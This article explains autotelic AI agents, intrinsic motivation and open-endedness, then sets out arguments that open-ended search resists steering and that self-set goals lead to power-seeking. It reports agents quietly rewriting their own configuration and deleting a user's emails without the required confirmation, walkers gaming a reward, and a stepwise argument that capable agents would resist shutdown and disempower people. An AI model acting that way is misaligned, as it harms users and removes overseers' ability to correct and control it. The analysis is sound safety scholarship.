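# AI agents that discover their own goals, and the dangers their designers did not intend

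## How an AI agent can set its own goals

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most agents get their goal from a person, such as an engineer who writes a scoring rule or a user who types a request. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Researchers build such agents because they want machines that keep learning skills, much as children do, without an engineer specifying every one in advance.

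Some people in AI safety think that an agent that picks its own goals could act in ways nobody intended, and faster than anyone can check, once it can also produce new science, technology or industrial strategies. Others answer that designers still write the rules the agent uses to pick its goals, and that current agents choose poor ones. They disagree partly because "goal" can mean several different things.

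### Rewards, policies and goals

Most work on autotelic agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *reward function* is a rule, often a short program, that scores what the agent does. The *policy* is the learned rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

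Even when an agent has a single goal that never changes, the engineer writes only the scoring, and training finds the behaviour. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers with a short reward function. The walkers earned 130 points per unit of forward movement, lost small amounts for tilting the body and straining the motors, and lost 100 points for falling. The formula doesn't describe walking, but walkers learned to walk because walking scored well. On very hard terrain, walkers that trained there from scratch instead learned to move forward a little, stop before the first dangerous obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

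An agent with many goals needs many reward functions. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies. The description might be a set of coordinates for a block, an image, or a sentence such as "grow any blue object". The policy takes the current situation and the description of the current goal as inputs, so one neural network can pursue any goal in the set. An autotelic agent picks its goals itself, while in ordinary multi-goal learning an engineer picks them.

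### The autotelic loop

For example, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, simulated a robot arm at a table with two cubes and gave it four kinds of goal: move the gripper to a point, push a cube to a spot, lift a cube to a point in the air, and stack one cube on the other.

The agent first proposes a goal by picking one of the four kinds and drawing a random target within that kind, such as a particular spot on the table for the first cube. It attempts the goal and stores a record of what happened. It then scores the attempt with the reward function for that kind of goal, which returns 0 if the outcome meets the goal and −1 if it does not. A learning algorithm uses these scores to update the policy. The agent repeats this cycle and tests itself from time to time, and the test results determine which kind of goal it is likely to practise next.

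Early on, nearly every attempt fails, so the agent learns very little. Hindsight relabelling helps with this by making use of failed attempts. If the arm tried to move the cube to spot A but the cube ended up at spot B, the attempt still shows how to reach B. The agent therefore replaces the original goal with the outcome and recalculates the reward. CURIOUS does this with a probability of 80% for each piece of experience it trains on.

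In most systems, the agent does less of the goal-setting than the name "autotelic" suggests. In their survey, Colas and colleagues distinguish four things such an agent could learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions count as valid goals, how often to pick each goal, and how to score an attempt. They call an agent autotelic even if it learns only the third, and they find few systems that learn all four. In CURIOUS, for example, the designers wrote the four kinds of goal and the reward function for each, and the agent decides only how to divide its practice among them.

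### Intrinsic motivation

An agent that sets its own goals still needs something to make one goal more attractive than another. This is usually an *intrinsic motivation*, a built-in drive that rewards the agent without any outside task. The term comes from psychology, where it means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the first such algorithms to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1990 and 1991. Other researchers largely overlooked that work until a revival in the mid-2000s.

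The simplest drive is novelty. The agent counts how often it has been in each situation and receives a smaller reward each time it returns. Similarly, when it selects goals, it favours parts of the goal space where it has rarely been.

A second drive is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. Without receiving the game score during training, one version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suspect this is partly because game designers place unfamiliar parts in the direction of progress.

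Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw. Television static is always unpredictable, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching it and stays there. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a three-dimensional maze containing a television that the agent could control.

Learning progress, the third drive, is meant to avoid that problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares it with prediction-error curiosity. If e₁ is the model's error on an event before it trains on that event, and e₂ is its error afterwards, then prediction-error curiosity gives a reward of e₁, while learning progress gives e₁ − e₂. The model does not improve on static, so the learning-progress reward there is close to zero on average, however large the error. A single before-and-after comparison is noisy, so Bhaskara and Wang replace e₂ with a learned estimate of the error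 that would remain after full training. In a small grid world that mixed learnable events with random ones, this version produced a more accurate model than either prediction error or visit counts.

For an agent that sets goals, the natural quantity is progress in success, not in prediction. Suppose an agent has three goals and measures its success rate on each before and after a stretch of practice. CURIOUS turns those measurements into a practice schedule with this formula, where N is the number of kinds of goal, LPᵢ is the change in success rate on kind i, and ε is a share of practice that the agent spreads at random:

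pᵢ = ε × 1/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

| Goal | Success before | Success after | Progress | Share of practice (ε = 0) | Share of practice (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 7% | 12% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 89% | 78% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 4% | 10% |

The three changes add up to 0.28, and each goal's share of the agent's time is its change divided by that total. Goal A is still too hard and goal C is nearly mastered, so the agent works on goal B almost all the time.

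The schedule changes over time. Suppose that in the next stretch B levels off, going from 0.65 to 0.67, while A starts to improve, from 0.12 to 0.20, and C falls from 0.96 to 0.86 for lack of practice. The formula uses absolute values, so a loss counts as much as a gain. With ε at zero, the shares become 40% for A, 10% for B and 50% for C, and the agent goes back to practicing what it is forgetting. Without the random share, a goal that shows no change would get no practice, and the agent would never find out that a goal once out of reach had become learnable.

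CURIOUS measures success by spending a tenth of its attempts on self-tests. This works for a handful of goal types but is impractical for thousands of goals written in ordinary language. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict its own success rate on any goal from the goal's wording, so a result on one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. The agent compares its current estimate with an older one and samples goals in proportion to the difference. In a text-based world built for the study, it mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups beforehand.

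The content of the goals doesn't affect this calculation, so Goal B would get 89% of the practice whether it meant stacking cubes or picking locks.

### From obstacle courses to goals in words and code

POET, the system behind the two-legged walkers, was an early attempt to have an algorithm invent problems and solve them in a single run. It starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. Periodically, it makes random changes to its existing obstacle courses, such as widening a gap or raising a stump. It adds a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. POET also repeatedly tests whether a walker from one course does better on another than that course's own walker. This process produced courses that direct training could not solve. On three of them, walkers trained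 from scratch scored at most 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 points, while POET's own walkers exceeded the 230 points that count as success.

POET could only vary a few numbers that its designers had chosen, such as gap width and stump height. Language models removed that limit. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*

Voyager connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to the video game Minecraft, which has no set ending. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings, belongings and past successes and failures, and proposes the next task in plain words. It then writes a program to carry out the task. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the attempt worked, and the system saves working programs in a library for reuse. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared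 with, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

Language models now also write goals as code. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses one model to plan what sort of behaviour is missing and another to write a Python reward program meant to produce it. Language models are appealing for this task because they are assumed to have absorbed from human text some sense of what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It compared five models with 175 people in a game that let players choose their own goals, and no model matched the human pattern.

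### The rule behind the goals

In nearly all these systems, the goals change but the designers' rule for proposing, scoring and keeping them (the *goal-selection rule*) stays the same. The robot arm moves from practicing reaching to practicing stacking, but it always divides its practice in proportion to learning progress. POET's courses get harder while its thresholds stay at 50 and 300. Voyager moves from seeking wood to seeking diamonds under the same instruction, to discover "as many diverse things as possible". Habitats replaces whole reward programs but always uses the same test to decide which ones to keep.

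The survey by Colas and colleagues describes systems that train a second network to propose goals. The goals this network proposes change as it learns, but the reward that trains it is fixed and favors goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. A fixed rule therefore still shapes the agent's goals, though less directly.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods all keep some "engineered signal or generator". Its experiments gave coding agents a body on a simulated island, the opening message "Begin", and no task. In the main experiment, the agents also had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. The agents set goals in plain words, such as spelling a name in blocks or reaching a height of 30 units, without committing to them firmly. Nobody wrote a formula for choosing among such goals, and the choice came from the language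 model's earlier training, its instructions and its accumulated notes. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, but designers could not read a selection rule from them as they can read POET's thresholds.

Much of the dispute is about how much a fixed rule for choosing goals constrains a capable agent. People who think the danger is manageable can correctly point out that humans wrote the rule and can inspect and change it. People who are worried can point out, also correctly, that a rule like "practise whatever you are improving at fastest" leaves the content of the goals almost entirely open.

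### Three meanings of "a new goal"

Most new goals in this literature are *practice goals*, which the agent sets for itself, pursues to build a skill, and then drops. One example is pushing a cube to a random spot.

An *instrumental subgoal* is one that an agent adopts only because it helps to reach another goal. The curiosity-driven Atari agents of Burda and colleagues behaved as if survival were such a subgoal. They avoided dying, although nothing rewarded survival and the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death sent an agent back to the beginning, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so dying did little to satisfy its curiosity. The experiment did not test whether the network represented survival as an aim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many very different final goals favour the same subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources.

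A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which the agent tailors everything else it does. When the robot arm switches from pushing to stacking, its final goal, to the extent that it has one at all, is still to improve. That goal would change only if designers rewrote the selection rule, an agent with the access and ability to do so rewrote it, or training left the policy aiming at something other than what the reward function scores.

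Evidence about one of these ways of setting goals does not carry over to the others. Inventing many practice goals is not evidence that an agent's final goal is drifting. An agent with a fixed final goal can still form troublesome subgoals, as the Atari agents did when they avoided death under a drive that never changed.

### Open-endedness

Many researchers want a process that never runs out, which they call *open-ended*, rather than just an agent that works through a list. Sigaud and colleagues proposed a minimal definition in which a process is open-ended if, over an infinite horizon, it keeps producing from time to time something that an observer considers new. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) added a second condition. They define a system as open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and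 learnable.

In the formal version, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, skills, findings or goals. An observer uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. L(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t.

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

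Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition, novelty, means that whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder for it to predict. The second, learnability, means that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. The noisy television shows why Hughes and colleagues require both. An observer of plain static gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no later screen is harder to predict than an earlier one, so novelty fails. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but learnability fails because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

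Setting one's own goals and being open-ended are separate properties. The robot arm with four kinds of goal sets its own goals but will run out of things to learn. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within the game of Go because it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players but that they could learn from. AlphaGo did not set its own goal, which was always to win at Go. Open-endedness can also be temporary. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training.

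The definition depends on the observer and on what the observer chooses to count as a prediction error. It doesn't account for harm or benefit unless someone builds them into that choice. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. For safety, they treat human observers as the most important, because a superhuman system with a larger memory could keep learning from its own products after people no longer can.

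## The case that a search for novelty cannot be reliably steered

The definition of open-endedness allows for harmful products, so a designer who wants only good ones has to steer the system. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can do that reliably. They first contrast open-ended search with directed search, the usual way of training AI. In directed search, an engineer writes the desired outcome as a formula, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. In open-ended search, the engineer sets up conditions that tend to produce interesting things and sees what turns up.

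### Where a designer's intention can slip away

Ecoffet and colleagues divide the process into three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes for, including the usually unspoken hope that the results will do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have *agent incentives*, which are whatever they in effect pursue.

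In directed search, the reward closely matches what the designer wants. An engineer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce what the experimenter wants. POET's designers hoped for increasingly capable walkers, but they wrote a rule for admitting new obstacle courses. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy, who influences what people make only through the rules.

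The step from explicit incentives to agent incentives can also go wrong. Their example is human evolution, which they treat as if someone had run it in the hope of getting beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and intelligence appeared even though it has no obvious connection with that incentive. But humans don't spend their lives maximising their number of descendants. They have hunger, sexual desire and other drives that used to lead to survival and children, and those drives stayed when their surroundings changed. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

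Safety researchers usually tell this story as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues add that the drift also produced much of what people value. Humans used reason, which originally helped them survive, to question their own desires and build institutions with other ends. Love, justice, creativity and spiritual experience would all look like waste in a society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction. A common fear in AI safety is an agent that never drifts, such as an imaginary superintelligence that seizes the planet's resources to make paperclips because that was its objective. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that in an open-ended search, it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

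The people who approve of humanity's drift away from maximising reproduction are themselves products of that drift. If an experimenter had run evolution to get as many descendants as possible, contraception would count as a failure, and with AI, humans are in the experimenter's position. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise this, and write that safety may depend on whether the agents would respect the moral worth of humans, which might be more likely if there are moral truths that any rational agent can discover. The human case is therefore a good reason to doubt that drift always ends badly, but little reason to expect an AI's drift to suit people.

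### How good is the comparison with evolution?

Other writers dispute that evolution is an example of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing because they had other interests, the fossil record should contain the ruins of their civilisations, and it doesn't. This is a fair point about outcomes, but it is compatible with the claim about aims, because humans became numerous while mostly wanting things other than descendants. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* takes roughly this view. The commenter grants that it is sloppy to call fitness evolution's objective, but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy for training that instils the wrong aims.

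*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes a more useful objection, that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like raw natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a similar distinction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection emerges in an open environment that nobody controls.

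Open-ended searches fall at different points between an ecosystem and a breeding program. Tierra, an artificial-life system from the early 1990s, was an ecosystem. Self-copying programs competed for space in a shared computer memory without anyone scoring them, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. POET is closer to breeding because its designers fixed the rule for admitting new courses, but no person reviewed each course before the algorithm admitted it.

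Attempts to steer biological processes have had mixed results, as examples from Ecoffet and colleagues show. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The foxes suggest that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced, at least when they control the breeding, but interventions in an ecology that is already running have a worse record.

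Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know which example AI will follow, and they offer few confident recommendations. To find out, they propose running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, continuing each copy with different random numbers, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies all ended up in similar places, designers would have a basis for steering the search. They compare the broader dilemma to a choice between two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, including better weapons, while the other has a central agency that controls research so tightly that progress nearly stops.

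### Safety checks that go out of date

A designer may also steer a system well at first and lose track of it later as it keeps changing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this problem. The paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, connects the subject to self-evolving agents (agents that change their own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights as they work) and adds incidents from 2026.

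Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety test done today may not cover what the system produces tomorrow. In their notation, h(A) is the harm an artifact A would cause and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and an artifact counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails when an earlier artifact has Rₜ ≤ ε and a later one has Rₜ > ε.

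This formula is weaker than the worry behind it. It uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artifacts, so the observer who passes the earlier one could already tell that the later one is too risky. A parallel formula for alignment with human values works the same way, since the old evaluator gives the later artifact a bad score. In both cases, repeating the old test would catch the problem. Neither formula covers the worse case, in which the old test keeps passing artifacts that are dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test for. Sheth and colleagues also concede that their alignment formula doesn't follow from novelty and learnability, because it needs a separate account of what humans value.

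Their examples come from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. One OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. A safety review on the first day would have examined instructions that were soon out of date. In another case, an agent started deleting a user's emails after a routine for saving memory had discarded the instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. That failure was serious, but it tells us little about searches for novelty, because the agent was carrying out an ordinary task and had lost an instruction.

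Testing the parts of a system separately may not be enough either. Sheth and colleagues warn that agents with harmless individual incentives can settle into a harmful pattern together. Hughes and colleagues had raised the same problem, and added that two open-ended systems might interact so badly that neither produces anything new, leaving people without new answers to new problems. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that no society of AI agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human intervention and lasting safety. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out lasting safety in a society that people can inspect and correct, because that society isn't completely isolated.

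Sheth and colleagues also expect that it will be hard to work out afterwards why something went wrong. Small differences early in a run can have large effects later, so an investigator who changes one early event to see what it caused will also change everything that came after it. This argument is convincing for agents that deal with live websites and people, but less so for a search inside a simulator, where researchers can save the random seeds and intermediate products and replay most of what happened.

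### Does novelty make a system unpredictable?

Sheth and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that unpredictability is part of what open-endedness is. If that were right, and if unpredictability made a system unsafe, good engineering would not help much. They derive the claim in one step from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. Under that definition's novelty condition, an observer who stops learning at time t will always face some later artifact with a higher expected prediction error. Sheth and colleagues assume that a higher error corresponds to a lower probability in the observer's model, and conclude that some later artifact always has a lower expected probability.

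The conclusion doesn't follow, because the average error and the average probability can rise together. One common error measure is −ln p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. Suppose that p is always 0.5 for an earlier artifact, so the error is 0.69. For a later artifact, p is 0.9 four times out of five and 0.001 the fifth time. The average error rises to 1.47, but the average probability also rises, to 0.72. With this error measure, one can fix the conclusion by stating it in terms of the average logarithm of the probability, but then it only restates the novelty condition, and the derivation adds nothing to the definition.

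A bigger problem is that the observer in the novelty condition has stopped learning, while people who watch an AI system usually keep learning about it. Under the learnability condition, an observer who has seen more of the past predicts any given artifact better, but the two conditions don't determine whether that observer keeps up with new artifacts. Each formula in this table gives a possible expected error on artifact T for an observer who has seen t artifacts. All three satisfy both conditions, since the error rises with T and falls with t. The other columns give the error on the next artifact.

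| Expected error on artifact T | After 1 artifact | After 10 artifacts | After 100 artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T² − t² | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| (T − t)/t | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With the first formula, the observer stays equally far behind forever. With the second, the observer falls further and further behind, even though each artifact becomes easier to predict as it gets closer. With the third, the observer becomes nearly perfect at predicting the next artifact, but the distant future remains hard to predict. An open-ended system could behave in any of these ways, so finding out which requires measurement.

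The definition also rules out one of the worst cases. Hughes and colleagues point out that if a system's products became so complex that people could learn nothing from them, the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers and might also be unsafe. This danger is real, but it arises when people can no longer learn from the system, so it does not follow from a definition that requires them to keep learning.

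A system can also be unpredictable without being dangerous. A chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without foreseeing any of its moves. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Go. They count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, but they also imagine an oracle that knows perfect play and tracks only how often successive versions of the program beat it, and this oracle would never see anything new. How predictable a system is therefore depends on what the observer is trying to predict, and for safety the observer needs to predict harm.

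Sheth and colleagues partly answer this. We can predict the result of the chess game because we know the program is trying to win, and they argue that open-ended systems have no such fixed objective. This overstates the case for present systems, nearly all of which have a fixed rule for selecting goals. Ecoffet and colleagues more accurately call the explicit incentive indirect. Still, a rule that rewards novelty is much less informative than the rules of chess. We can know that a chemistry system will look for new and learnable molecules without knowing whether the next one will be a medicine or a poison.

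A narrower version of the original claim is still worth taking seriously. If a system searches a domain that contains dangerous products, and its selection rule doesn't account for danger, then a long record of safe products is weak evidence that later ones will be safe, because the search is designed to move away from its earlier products. How much this matters depends on the domain. POET's next obstacle course was unpredictable but harmless, because it could only be another stretch of simulated terrain.

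### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

A search for new things has to try them, and some things are dangerous to try even once. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find what its designers want without ever testing something catastrophic. For example, they ask whether it could discover many new ways for a robot to move without trying one that drives it into a wall. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem that gives some reason for pessimism.

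Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1, over and over without a restart. The value V of a policy at some point is a weighted average of the future rewards it can expect from there, and V* is the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

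V* − V → 0 with probability 1.

This requirement is fairly modest. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it, as long as the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

The theorem also assumes that, in the real environment, no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Given this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which roughly means that after some point no action can bring it about. They get "killed or incapacitated" by applying this result to the agent's own destruction. Either it happens, or the agent becomes unable to cause it, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing much of its power to act.

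The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. If it gave one up for good, it would do badly in a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which trying that action once more would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too. If opportunities for self-destruction keep coming up, the agent will therefore take them infinitely often. With a 1% chance of destruction each time, the probability of survival is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

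The theorem also covers harm to people, if the harm shows up in the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards. But it concerns an unlimited future and gives no date by which anything must happen. It also applies only to agents that meet the optimality requirement, and a sensible agent might not. A *Bayes-optimal* agent, which weighs the possible environments by how probable it considers them, can decide that further exploration isn't worth it.

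In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. If the discount factor is 0.9, so that each step counts for 10% less than the one before, it makes sense to try the uncertain action at the start, because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

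None of the agents that invent their own practice goals is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but some have a similar weakness. The robot arm in CURIOUS spends a fixed share of its practice on kinds of goal chosen at random. With three kinds of goal and a random share of 20%, each kind always gets at least 6.7% of the practice. If every attempt at one kind carried a small fixed risk of permanent damage, that damage would almost certainly happen eventually. This wouldn't matter in a simulator, because the researchers can start again.

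One obvious solution is for the agent to ask someone who knows better. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, needs the mentor less and less, and ends up performing at least as well as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why an agent needs some help of this kind. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn safely if it can ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations and if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In the long run, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

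The guarantee weakens quickly as the world gets more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce it to about 3% of its original size when n is 1, but only to 53% when n is 10. The guarantee is also hard to apply to open-ended search, because Plaut and colleagues measure success against the mentor, and open-ended search is meant to reach places where no mentor has been.

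### The trade-off with speed, and three objections

Asking for help and checking each new product both take time. Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed (how fast a system generates artifacts) and novelty (how original they are). They advise striking the balance openly and according to the use. Art and games can tolerate more risk, while drug discovery should go more slowly. Caution could add a lot of time to a process that is already slow. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

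They also make the stronger claim that improving any two of the three necessarily makes the third worse. They don't derive this, and it could only be true of a system that is already as efficient as it can be. A search with a slow and careless checking routine could replace it with a faster and stricter one, becoming both faster and safer without becoming less original. Their evidence is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures suggest that the system grew faster than anyone could secure it, but they don't show that equally fast growth with better security was impossible.

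Sheth and colleagues consider three objections to their position, including that groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without rules imposed from above. They reply that coordination isn't the same as safety, and that what happens in a controlled experiment may not last over a long and loosely supervised run. Their reply seems right, since agents can also coordinate on something harmful, but it doesn't show that they are likely to.

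Another objection is that open-ended search makes AI safer, because it can generate a wide variety of attacks on a model so that developers can fix the weaknesses before release. Those who make the case against steerability accept this benefit but answer that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. The example deserves more weight than they give it. Such a search looks for harmful outputs on purpose, and it is useful because those outputs go only to a test team. If that is typical, the danger depends more on where the outputs go than on how novel they are.

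The last objection is that safety measures for such systems may either fail or be so restrictive that they destroy the benefits, and that too much caution would slow valuable work. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that finding risks early can prevent an overreaction later. This answer is in tension with their position statement, which calls for dealing with the risks "before further development". It also addresses only the complaint about slowing work. If the sceptics are right that constraints will fail, the remedies that Sheth and colleagues propose, such as oversight that evolves with the system, may fail too, and studying the risks early would mainly provide a reason not to deploy the system at all.

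## The case that self-set goals lead to seeking power

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining power. If it is right, we can expect an agent that picks its own goals to seek power, even though we can't say what it will want the power for.

### The argument in steps

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, put forward an early version of the idea in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. The full argument, from goals to danger, goes roughly like this:

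1. A capable agent has final goals and chooses the actions it expects to achieve them.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, the same few things make success more likely. The usual list is survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, resources, knowledge and greater abilities.
3. A capable agent will therefore tend to pursue these things.
4. People can switch the agent off, change its goals or use resources that it needs.
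5. A capable agent will therefore tend to take power away from people, unless its goals give it enough reason not to.

Survival is the easiest item to accept. In a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help most agents from the stronger claim that most agents will pursue it. The danger argument needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to defend than the last. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Defending the strongest claim requires showing that agents will care so little about such things that power outweighs them.

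### What can be proved about random goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests the earlier steps mathematically. In its model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the probability-weighted average of these numbers. At each point in the tree, each strategy open to the agent produces a *lottery*, which is a list of the probabilities of every outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

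Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the function equally likely, no region of possible functions may have zero probability, and the agent must, with probability 1, care about something. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if such an agent, choosing between any two positions, is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1.

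Whether power is convergent depends on what counts as a larger set of lotteries:

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Lotteries that surround the weaker position's on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak only |
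| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose one position guarantees outcome A, while another offers a choice between A and B. If agents have random preferences and none is indifferent between A and B, half prefer B and take the second position. The other half prefer A, which they can get from either position, so they choose either with equal probability. In total, 75% of the agents take the position with more options.

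To illustrate interiority, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The other lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that cares which outcome it gets will choose the second position. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power work somewhat like this. Survival also gives an agent more power, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it had died. Agents that strictly prefer a stronger position will also give something up, or run some risk, to reach it.

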